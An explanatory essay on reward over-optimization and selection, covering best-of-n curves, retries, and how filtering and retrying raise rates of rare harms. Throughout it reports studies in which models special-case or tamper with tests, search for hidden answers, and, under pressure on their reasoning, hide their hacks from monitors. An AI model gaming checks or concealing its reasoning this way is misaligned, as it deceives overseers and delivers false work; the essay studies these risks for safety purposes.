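In their 2020 work on summarizing Reddit posts, Stiennon and colleagues trained a reward model on human comparisons of summaries, optimized a language model against it to varying degrees, and asked people to judge the results. People preferred the summaries produced with mild optimization to the original model's. With heavy optimization, people liked the summaries less and less, while the reward model's predicted ratings rose. In best-of-n selection, summary quality peaked sooner and at a lower level with ROUGE, an older measure that counts overlapping words, than with a learned reward model.

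Human judgments are expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labeled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that two simple curves fit the gain in gold score:

best-of-n: gain = d(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β·ln d)

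Here α describes how fast quality rises at first, and β describes how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. Both coefficients differed between the two methods and changed smoothly with proxy size. Larger proxies reached higher peaks.

Under the first curve, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. If quality peaks at 2 nats, or about 19 draws, it returns to its starting level at 8 nats, or about 8,100 draws. Under the second curve, the gain returns to zero when the KL divergence is e² (about 7.4) times its value at the peak.

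Reinforcement learning also used much more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach a given gold score, so Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare the amount of optimization across methods. Adding a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early, and didn't raise the gold score that reinforcement learning reached at a given divergence.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that a rise followed by a fall is a general property of a broad class of selection methods, including best-of-n. An example shows where the turning point comes from. Let u be an output's quantile under the proxy, and suppose the average true quality at that quantile is u − u⁹⁹. Quality then rises almost in step with the proxy until the top 5% of outputs, where it drops steeply to zero. The average quality under best-of-n is

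n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 99)

| Draws | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average true quality | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.09 |

The proxy is a good guide to 95% of outputs, yet choosing the best of 100 is no better than taking the first.

### Choosing how hard to select

As a remedy, Khalaf and colleagues propose HedgeTune, which uses a sample of outputs with known true scores to find the selection strength at which quality peaks. They also propose Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of outputs instead of a fixed n and comes close to the optimum of KL-penalized reinforcement learning. The harm limit for best-of-n also applies to Best-of-Poisson, with n replaced by the average number of draws.

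HedgeTune picks one setting for a task. *Best-of-Tails* picks one for each prompt, by looking at how the proxy scores are distributed near their maximum. With scores running from 0 to 1, it weights each response by

(1 + (α − 1)·r/λ)^(1/(α − 1))

where r is the score, λ sets the overall strength and α lies between 1 and 2. As α approaches 1, this becomes the exponential weight of KL-penalized reinforcement learning. At α = 2, the weight rises in a straight line with the score, as it does in Huang and colleagues' chi-squared method. The choice makes an enormous difference when λ is small. At λ = 0.1, a response with a perfect score gets about 22,000 times the weight of one that scores zero when α is close to 1, 36 times at α = 1.5, and 11 times at α = 2.

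The method moves α toward 2 when the scores have what the paper calls a heavy tail. The scores are bounded, so a heavy tail here means that many responses score near the maximum, where the proxy doesn't separate good responses from overrated ones. When high scores are rare, the method selects more aggressively. In Kwa and colleagues' theorems, "heavy tail" instead meant rare, enormous errors.

The experiments tested three language models of 2 to 7 billion parameters and four reward models on three sets of math and multiple-choice questions, where the gold standard was whether the answer was correct. A fourth test used open-ended instructions, with another reward model as the gold standard. For each question, the researchers generated 4,096 responses and then simulated selection among up to 1,024 of them.

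Best-of-n typically improved accuracy at first, then lowered it while the proxy score kept rising. The chi-squared method avoided this decline but stopped improving early. The adaptive method did best with Mistral-7B on competition math, scored by a 2-billion-parameter reward model. In other settings it sometimes only matched one of the fixed methods, such as best-of-n for Llama-3-3B on multiple-choice questions. With fewer than about 50 responses, its estimate of the tail can be too noisy to set α well.

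Both approaches rely on a single proxy. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, combine several. SLOP stands for "sharpened logarithmic opinion pool", which multiplies the probabilities that several models give to an answer, each raised to its own power:

Q(x) ∝ p₁(x)^ω₁ · p₂(x)^ω₂ · … · p_m(x)^ω_m

Researchers tune the powers, which can be negative, on a small set of questions with known answers. In one test, a vision model answered multiple-choice science questions with help from an artificial proxy whose accuracy the researchers could set. The model alone was right 63.4% of the time, or 66.1% if it always gave its most likely answer. Always following the proxy gave the proxy's accuracy, however low. With tuned powers, accuracy stayed near or above the model's own. When the proxy was right less than about 40% of the time, roughly the rate of random guessing,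 the best power for it was negative, because its preference for an answer was evidence against that answer.

The second test used grade-school math. One of four small language models wrote up to 200 answers to each question, and all four scored them. The researchers set the weights using 200 questions and tested them on another 1,119. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over different numbers of draws.

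| Model writing the answers | Single answer | Best-of-n with the best scorer | Highest SLOP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7 | 59.4 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1 | 63.2 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6 | 75.5 | 76.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5 | 84.5 | 84.3 |

Most of the gain comes from selection itself. Pooling adds one to three points for the three weaker models and nothing for the strongest. For the two weakest models, Phi-3.5-mini received by far the largest weight, so much of their improvement comes from having a better model judge their answers.

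A pool of scorers helps less when its members make the same mistakes. Wang and colleagues calculate the effect for questions with two possible answers and normally distributed scores. If each scorer alone is right 69% of the time, a pool of four with independent errors is right 84% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the pool is right only 74% of the time, and adding more scorers cannot raise that above 76%. Adding reward models trained on similar data may therefore do little to catch the errors they share.

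### What a gold score doesn't measure

These experiments are good evidence about lost quality because the experimenter knows the gold score of every output and can repeat the selection at any strength while changing nothing else. Their main weakness is that the gold scorer may be wrong, which matters more when it is a reward model than when it is an answer key.

These experiments provide very little evidence about rare harms. For each setting, *Best-of-Tails* ran ten trials on 1,319 grade-school math questions and selected one answer per question in each trial, for a total of about 13,000 answers. If selection raised the rate of a harm from one in a million to one in 10,000, about one of those answers would be harmful. Accuracy would change by at most a hundredth of a percentage point, far less than the margins of error in the SLOP experiments.

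The peak of a gold curve also doesn't indicate the safety margin. A developer who stops at a peak of 1,000 draws has avoided reward hacking, but unmeasured harms could still be up to 1,000 times as likely as they would be without selection.

The pool of unselected responses is more useful for this purpose. For each model, *Best-of-Tails* generated about 5.4 million answers to the math questions, enough to expect about five instances of a one-in-a-million harm. Averaging n·u^(n−1) over the proxy ranks u of those five would estimate how much best-of-n multiplies the harm, even if the harm never appeared among the selected responses. But five cases give only a rough estimate, and finding them requires screening millions of answers.

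### Labeling the training text

Selection can also happen before training. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, automatically scored training text for one of three faults: offensive language, personal information, or badly formatted code. They compared several ways of using the scores, including filtering out the bad documents. The best method was to put a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence or line of code, train on everything, and then prompt the model with a "good" marker.

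This method is return-conditioning with the fault as the label. It reduced undesirable text by up to a factor of ten, even when the researchers searched for prompts to provoke it, and the models did about as well on ordinary language tasks as models trained normally. Using the labels from the start also worked much better than training normally and correcting the model afterwards. The models had only about 124 million parameters.

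The result fits the theory of conditioning, because a "good" marker selects a common kind of output and excludes the harm by design. If nine tenths of the text is marked good, conditioning on the marker can make any other harm at most 1.11 times as frequent as it is in the full text.

A model that perfectly imitated the text marked "good" would produce nothing that the scorer would count as faulty, so the undesirable text that remained shows how far the models were from perfect imitation. These figures exclude faults that the scorers failed to detect, because the same scorers were used to label the text and evaluate the results.

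### Filtered data that taught cheating

*Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (Azarbal et al., 2025) reports a case in which training on perfectly filtered data, with no instances of cheating, made a model cheat more.

In one experiment, GPT-4o-mini received programming problems with some tests, one of which was wrong. An honest solution fails the wrong test. A model can pass it by adding a special case that returns the wrong answer for that one input, which counted as a hack. To collect training data, the experimenters added an instruction telling the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its solution. With this instruction, it hacked 28% of the time.

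Next, to remove the hacks, they drew ten responses per problem, picked honest ones, and had a language model check for any remaining hacks. The checker missed two or three, which they found by searching and reading the responses. That left 146 honest solutions, each with the reasoning that preceded it.

They then trained GPT-4o-mini on these solutions, either keeping the instruction to pass the tests in the training prompts or leaving it out, and tested it on new problems of the same kind. The responses in the two training sets were identical, but hacking fell when they kept the instruction and rose well above its original rate when they left it out.

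The filter checked only the final code. In half of the responses it kept, the model mentioned the tests in its reasoning, and in 32% it stated there that it intended to pass them. In one response, the model considered adding a condition to get around the incorrect test, but it wrote the correct function first and never added the condition.

Conditioning explains how this reasoning survived. A filter leaves the relative probabilities of the outputs that pass unchanged, so it removes this reasoning only to the extent that the reasoning leads to failure. Suppose 60% of the responses written under the instruction contain reasoning about how to pass the tests, and 45% of those end in a hack, compared with 2.5% of the other responses. The overall hack rate is then 28%, as in the experiment. After a perfect filter, 46% of the remaining responses still contain the reasoning. If the model reasons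 this way only 10% of the time without the instruction, then training it on the filtered responses with the instruction removed teaches it to do so more than four times as often.

The 1/p limit on how much a filter can increase the probability of any behavior doesn't rule this out. With a pass rate of 72%, filtering makes no response more than 1.39 times as likely as it was with the instruction. But leaving the instruction out changes the base distribution, and nothing limits how much more common a habit may be with the instruction than without it.

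This explains the reasoning but not the hacks, because a model that imitated the filtered data perfectly would never hack. The hacks must come from how the model generalizes from 146 examples. The probability of a hack is the probability that the model thinks about how to pass the tests, times the probability that it hacks after thinking about it, plus a small remainder for hacks without such thinking. Training raised the first probability and presumably lowered the second. If the first rises from 10% to 46% and the second falls from 50% to 30%, the hack rate rises from about 5% to 14%.

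By the same arithmetic, a model that already hacks a lot should hack less after training, because it has little left to learn about thinking of hacks. When Azarbal and colleagues trained other models on the same solutions, hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell, as predicted, in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had high rates to begin with. In every model, leaving out the instruction still led to more hacking than keeping it.

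Subliminal learning, in which a model passes on a trait through data that seem unrelated to it, can't fully explain these results. It usually depends on both models having the same origin, but the solutions written by GPT-4o-mini also affected other models. It may still explain why the effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini itself.

The most informative test, training on the code without the reasoning, is still missing. Commenters suggested it, and several expected the effect to disappear. Azarbal agreed that the test would be valuable. The evidence also comes from only one kind of programming problem and a closely related multiple-choice version. Azarbal and colleagues say that the mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today.

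The procedure itself is common, however. Developers often find a prompt that improves a model's work, collect the good results, and train on them without the prompt so that users don't need it. The company with the server scripts might ask for the fastest possible script by any means, discard every script that skips the backup check, and train on the rest. Even with this perfect filter, the model might still learn to look for checks it could skip.

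A less careful filter adds a more direct risk because it can leave hacks in the training data. Wang (2026) built Countdown-Code, a test environment in which a model can either solve an arithmetic puzzle or tamper with the program that checks the solution. Models learned to tamper even when only a small fraction of their training examples contained tampering. The two or three hacks that Azarbal and colleagues' automatic checker missed would have made up about 2% of their data.

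One remedy, a later method that Azarbal calls recontextualization, reverses the swap. Developers generate responses with a prompt that discourages misbehavior and then train on them with a prompt that is more tolerant of it, so the habits that remain after filtering are careful ones.

### Training pressure on the written reasoning

Penalizing suspicious reasoning directly is another apparent remedy. Azarbal acknowledged in the discussion that the results seem to favor this, but called it "the forbidden technique" because it may teach a model to hide its reasoning rather than change its behavior.

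Google examined what happens when scoring includes the reasoning a model writes before its answers, using a small training run that was not part of any production model. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the model used words related to hacking 61% less often in its reasoning over the course of training, while features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that its reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

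A developer who monitored only the model's words would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half. In a comparable run where the scoring process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This is fairly good evidence that pressure on the reasoning caused the model to mention hacking less, though it comes from a single pair of runs.

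A filter on visible misbehavior would have had a very different effect from this run. Suppose 20% of the model's solutions were hacks at the start, and the number of hacks grew by the same 26% as the features associated with them. The table compares the run with a single perfect filter that discards every hack the model discusses openly.

| Share of all solutions | Start | After filtering out open hacks | After the training run |
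|---|---|---|---|
| Hacks discussed openly | 17.8% | 0% | 16.0% |
| Silent hacks | 2.2% | 2.7% | 9.2% |
| All hacks | 20% | 2.7% | 25.2% |

The filter removes open hacks, so silent hacks make up a slightly larger share of what remains. In the training run, silent hacks became about four times as common, and overall hacking increased.

The difference arises because this was reinforcement learning, which repeatedly selects from a changing model, whereas the filter selects only once. A hack that earns a good score for the solution and leaves no trace in the reasoning scores above average in every batch, so its advantage compounds. Cohen and colleagues' Mixtral teacher gradually went silent through the same kind of repeated reinforcement.

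On the table's assumptions, the number of openly discussed hacks fell by only about 10% under the pressure, while hack-related words fell by 61%. The model apparently still mentioned many of its hacks, but more briefly or in other terms.

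## Regeneration, prompt search and retries in deployed systems

In ordinary use, people often select outputs without thinking of it as selection. A user regenerates an answer they dislike, a developer tries several prompts and keeps the one that gave the best result, a coding agent revises its program until the tests pass, and a team reruns a pipeline that failed. Researchers running an experiment decide how many outputs to draw, but in these cases usually nobody knows the total number of attempts behind the output that the company finally uses, although people may remember their own retries.

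### Counting every attempt

The harm limit for best-of-n extends to all of these cases. Suppose there are N attempts and attempt i is harmful with probability h_i. The kept output can be harmful only if at least one attempt was harmful, and the probability of that is at most the sum of the separate probabilities:

P(kept output is harmful) ≤ h₁ + h₂ + … + h_N

As with best-of-n, the selection method doesn't matter. The attempts also don't have to be independent or come from the same prompt or even the same model.

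Suppose a developer at the company with the server scripts tries five prompts and generates eight scripts from each, and the team goes through this process 25 times before choosing a script. That makes 5 × 8 × 25 = 1,000 attempts. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping the backups, the chance that the chosen script wipes them is at most one in 1,000. That limit is ten times what the company's margin allows.

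The harm rate can differ between prompts, because each prompt changes the distribution that the model samples from. If one of the five prompts asks for speed above all else and raises the harm rate to 20 in a million, its 200 attempts add 4,000 in a million to the sum. The other 800 attempts add 800 in a million, so the limit rises to nearly one in 200.

People usually stop when they are satisfied, so N is rarely fixed in advance. Each term in the sum is then the probability that attempt i takes place and is harmful. If every attempt has the same harm rate h whatever happened before it, the sum is h times the average number of attempts.

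An agent's later attempts may be worse than its first. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) models an agent whose failed attempts stay in its context (the text it reads before acting) and raise its error rate on the next try. A harm rate measured on first attempts would then underestimate the rate on later ones.

An agent can also do harm during an attempt that it later abandons. If a script wipes the backups while the agent is testing it, choosing a different script doesn't bring them back. In this case the sum is the exact expected number of harmful attempts. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) studies a common version of the problem, in which an agent calls an outside tool and gets no reply in time. Retrying may repeat an action that already happened, and not retrying may leave the task unfinished.

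### Retrying until the tests pass

Suppose an agent writes programs until one passes the tests. One attempt in 1,000 is a cheat that always passes, such as a program that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected answers. Honest solutions also always pass, and everything else fails. If c is the rate of cheats and g the rate of honest solutions, then

share of accepted outputs that are cheats = c/(c + g)

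| Honest solutions | Average number of attempts | Accepted outputs that are cheats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 91 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 500 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 909 | 91% |
| None | 1,000 | 100% |

The model's rate of cheating and the tests are the same in every row. Only the difficulty of the task changes, and it determines whether cheats are a minor problem or nearly everything the company receives. A margin of 100 would cover only the first two rows.

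The attempt-counting rule is exact here because the agent stops at the first cheat it produces. An average of 91 attempts at a cheat rate of one in 1,000 gives 9.1%, which is the actual share of cheats.

### Resampling with imperfect tests

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied this problem with language models that write programs. They used two collections of short Python problems, HumanEval and MBPP, whose original tests miss many errors. They accepted solutions that passed the original tests, then checked them against a much larger set of tests.

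On any one problem, sampling more solutions makes it more likely that one will pass the check, but doesn't change the share of passing solutions that are wrong. Accuracy therefore has a ceiling that more sampling can't raise. Weaker models had lower ceilings because a larger share of their passing solutions were wrong. Even with unlimited attempts, many of them could not match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o, the strongest model compared.

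Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worth making if a wrong solution does damage. They gave one point for a correct solution and deducted points for a wrong one that passed. When the deduction was four points, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined, even if computing power was free. When the deduction was large enough, the best number was zero.

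Across a mixture of problems, the share of wrong solutions among those accepted rises with each attempt, because the easy problems drop out early. Stroebl and colleagues use a simple model of Llama 3.1 8B, in which it has an 87% chance of solving each easy problem and a 13% chance of solving each hard one, and 58% of the problems are easy. The tests accept every right answer and a quarter of the wrong ones. On these figures, about 16% of the solutions accepted on the first attempt are wrong, compared with 58% of those accepted on the third, when 97% of the remaining problems are hard.

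The experiments used 2024 models and short problems, but Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, extended the analysis to mathematics, science questions and software engineering. If an attempt passes the check with probability s, and both passes and is correct with probability a, the chance of ending up with a correct answer within N attempts is

(a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The first factor is the ceiling, and the second is the chance that at least one answer passes. Iyengar also proves that when wrong answers pass, they reduce the success rate by at most N times the rate at which they pass. This bound is another case of the attempt-counting rule.

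Iyengar found that wrong answers from stronger models pass a fixed set of tests more often. Across 17 models on HumanEval, the rate ran from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Stronger models can still have higher ceilings because they give far fewer wrong answers. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and a strong one 90%, then at those two rates about 12% of the weak model's passing answers are wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's. But a developer who measured the tests' error rate with an old model can't assume that it holds for a new one.

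A wrong answer that passes the checker can be very far from a solution. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), the checker for a fluid-simulation task gave full marks to a 134-line program that simulated nothing. The program evaluated formulas printed in the task description and always reported an error of zero.

### Cheating when honest work stalls

Real coding agents seem to cheat more on hard tasks, whereas the agent in the retry example cheats at the same rate on every task. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave recent models 20 difficult repair tasks from large software projects, in an environment that didn't contain the answers. Nearly every model searched for the answers anyway. The models typically tried an honest solution first and searched once it stalled, and the searches were concentrated on the hardest tasks. Gui chose the tasks for their difficulty,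 so the results don't show how common this is in ordinary work. But if the cheating rate rises to one in 100 attempts on a task where honest solutions occur once in 10,000, cheats make up 99% of accepted outputs rather than 91%.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) deliberately created the case in the last row of the table. They changed tests to contradict the written instructions and told the models to follow the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. Allowing several submissions with feedback, instead of one, raised the average cheating rate on one set of impossible tasks from 33% to 38%, and the pass rate on the original version of those tasks from 80% to 83%.

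Feedback also matters when agents see each other's work. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, gave models passing solutions written by an agent that had learned to cheat. Some models rarely copied the cheats at first but did so after their own programs failed. When another model combined the work of several agents into a final program, cheats survived mainly when no honest candidate had passed and almost disappeared when at least one had. This result is encouraging for easy tasks, where honest candidates are common.

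More search doesn't reliably solve the problem. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) had agents write 30 programs, from a small parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could run one set of tests as often as they liked, while a second set remained hidden. All the models did almost perfectly on the visible tests, but a gap between their visible and hidden scores remained however long the search went on, and the worst gaps often grew. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap was about 27 percentage points larger for every tenfold increase in program size. Always keeping the version with the best visible score widened the gap for one agent and narrowed it for another.

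Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as cheating, which is too broad, because a genuine solution with a bug can also pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones. *Countdown-Code* counts only confirmed cheats, as a share of the solutions that pass. This measure, also used in the retry example, prevents a model that fails everything from getting a perfect score for honesty. After reinforcement learning, the share reached 41% for one 7-billion-parameter model.

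A falling cheating rate on a fixed set of problems can also mislead. According to *EvilGenie* (2025), models that solve more of its problems generally cheat less on them, but they may cheat on harder tasks instead. If users give better models harder work, the share of cheats among the outputs they accept may not fall.

### Estimating the harm rate of one attempt

To use the attempt-counting rule, the company needs a harm rate as well as a number of attempts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to forecast a rare behavior from a few hundred or a few thousand queries, none of which produced it.

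For each query, they measure the probability that the model's answer shows the behavior. When the behavior is one specific answer, they can calculate this directly from the model's token probabilities, however small it is. They then take the ten queries with the highest probabilities. Results from extreme-value theory suggest that, near the top, the score −ln(−ln p) rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries, so they fit a line to these ten points and extend it.

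Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a probability of e^(−20) (two in a billion) and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of e^(−14) (about one in a million). The second exponent is 0.7 times the first, and on a straight line the exponent is multiplied by 0.7 again with every further tenfold increase in the number of queries. The forecast is then about one in 1,000 for the riskiest query in 100,000 and nearly 1% for the riskiest in a million.

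With 900 queries, the forecasts for 90,000 queries were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of the tests on misuse. In a wider set of tests, they were this close 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one of n queries produces the behavior when the model answers each once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_n)

The chance that every answer is safe is the product of each answer's chance of being safe, so eight answers to one query count eight times. The risk of at least one harmful answer can become high even when no single query is dangerous. Forecasts of this risk based on 1,000 queries were typically off by about a factor of 20.

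A factor of 20 is useful to a company with a margin of 100, but it isn't enough to certify safety. The tests covered increases of at most a thousandfold and assumed that later queries come from the same distribution as the first ones. Retries break this assumption because people retry the requests that the model handled badly, and a test set of first requests contains too few of those.

To learn how often harmful scripts pass its tests, the company also needs a collection of harmful scripts from the model it uses. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares ways of producing realistic examples of rare behavior. None of the earlier training methods beat a simple baseline, which finds real examples by rejection sampling and then fine-tunes the model on them. Rejection sampling still takes about a million draws per example for a one-in-a-million harm.

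### How often people retry

People were sending ChatGPT about 29,000 messages a second by mid-2025, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. The number of those messages that are retries is much harder to find.

*Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) analyzes 250,000 conversations. When something went wrong, users tried a variation of their prompt in 22.3% of cases and started over in 0.8%. The 0.8% covers only users who started over in the same chat, since a user who opened a new chat to start over looks the same in the data as one with a new request.

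In *MonitrLLM* (2026), 61.5% of conversations had at least one follow-up prompt. Users reported failure in 30% of these, compared with 12% of conversations without a follow-up. But a follow-up can be a retry, a correction or the next step of a successful task. *When Agentic Retrieval Fails Silently* (2026) reports the same ambiguity with a creative assistant, where 44.4% of chat users reformulated their requests, mostly to adjust a design they had just received, for example by making it bluer.

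Some retries are hard to recognize even in the full text. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) gives the example of a user who sent the same request again with only the word "Best" added. Retries made with a regenerate button are easier to identify, and *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) uses them to define a retry rate, the share of responses that users regenerated at least once. This rate counts a response regenerated eight times the same as one regenerated once, so it doesn't give the number of attempts, which the attempt-counting rule requires.

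### Logging, caps and fresh checks

The simplest remedy is to log every attempt, including the discarded ones. The company can give each task an identifier that follows it through new prompts, new chats and pipeline reruns. The creative assistant's developers similarly found that users often made a design in one session and exported it in another, and they removed the resulting error by carrying an identifier along with the export. *AgentS4D* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents, turned off automatic retries so that unsafe outcomes would stay in the record.

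Logging uses storage and reduces users' privacy, because the company must keep text that users discarded. Someone also has to decide when two requests belong to the same task. A log doesn't prevent harm unless someone acts on the count.

A cap on retries does limit harm. If the agent gives up after K attempts, the chance that it delivers a cheat is at most K times the cheat rate. Iyengar's formula gives the exact results for the retry example:

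| Maximum attempts | Honest solutions 1 in 100: honest / cheat delivered | Honest solutions 1 in 10,000: honest / cheat delivered |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% / 1.8% | 0.2% / 2.0% |
| 100 | 61% / 6.1% | 0.9% / 9.5% |
| No cap | 91% / 9.1% | 9.1% / 91% |

The drawback is that with a cap of 20, the agent returns nothing for about 80% of the easier tasks and 98% of the harder ones. The cap greatly reduces the number of accepted cheats but not their proportion, so ten out of eleven accepted solutions to the harder task are still cheats.

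An agent that is running out of legitimate approaches can also hand the task back. Zhong and colleagues let models stop and ask for a human when they thought a task was flawed. This cut the cheating rate from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for OpenAI's o3, while slightly reducing performance on ordinary tasks. It reduced cheating much less for Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated successful cheating for every model, but the models then solved fewer ordinary tasks.

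The third remedy is a fresh check that plays no part in choosing the output. Suppose it catches 90% of cheats and never rejects honest work. On the easier task, the share of cheats among delivered solutions falls from 9% to 1%. On the harder task, which started with ten cheats for every honest solution, the share falls only to 50%.

The company must also not let the agent retry when a solution fails the fresh check. If the company applies the check once, it delivers a cheat for 9% of the harder tasks and nothing for 82%. If the agent retries until it passes both checks, the company delivers a cheat for half of those tasks. The fresh check is then part of the selection, so the company has no independent estimate of how often its agent cheats.

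Good new checks are hard to produce. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), tests written by language models wrongly rejected 58% to 92% of correct solutions. Discarding tests that rejected known correct solutions brought this down to 5% or less, but someone has to supply those solutions. If the company added unvalidated tests to the retry loop, and they rejected 58% of honest solutions but none of the cheats, the share of cheats among accepted solutions on the easier task would rise from 9% to 19%.

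Stricter tests have a similar drawback, because they can reject correct solutions. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), extra tests cut the share of wrong solutions that passed from 8.3% to 2.1%. They also rejected some supposedly correct solutions on 134 of 257 problems, partly because some of the new tests were invalid. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes an audit of programs that passed a weak set of tests and failed a stricter one. As the auditors refined their criteria, the share they judged actually wrong fell from 69% to 48%.

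A second reviewer may also share the first one's blind spots. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to a set of math problems were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Using nine judgments instead of one made almost no difference on those problems, though it helped on a set of science questions. In the multi-agent experiments of Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, reviewers blocked most cheats but also rejected some genuine solutions. Most reviewers let more cheats through when they knew the program had passed its tests, so a fresh reviewer should probably not see that result.

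### When nobody knows the number of attempts

Suppose the company examines 100,000 outputs that its staff kept and finds that 100 are harmful. If each was a first attempt, the model produces a harmful output once in 1,000 attempts. If staff made 1,000 attempts for each output they kept, the model's rate could be as low as one in a million.

The model could also be much worse than the kept outputs suggest, because people discard harmful outputs when they notice them. If one attempt in ten is harmful, and staff catch 99% of the harmful outputs and try again, about one in 900 kept outputs will be harmful. Unless the company records the number of attempts and what people discarded, it can't tell whether it needs a safer model, fewer retries or more careful staff.

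A good record on past work is also weak evidence about harder work. In the retry example, the share of cheats would rise from 1% to 91% if a company moved from the easiest tasks to the hardest solvable ones.

Harder tasks lead to both more retries and more failures, so comparing tasks with many retries to tasks with few doesn't isolate the effect of retrying. The higher failure rate after follow-up prompts in *MonitrLLM* could come entirely from harder requests. An operator could separate the effect of retrying from that of difficulty by randomly assigning different retry caps to similar tasks and auditing the outputs. Some users would get worse service during the trial, and for a one-in-a-million harm the operator would have to audit millions of outputs.
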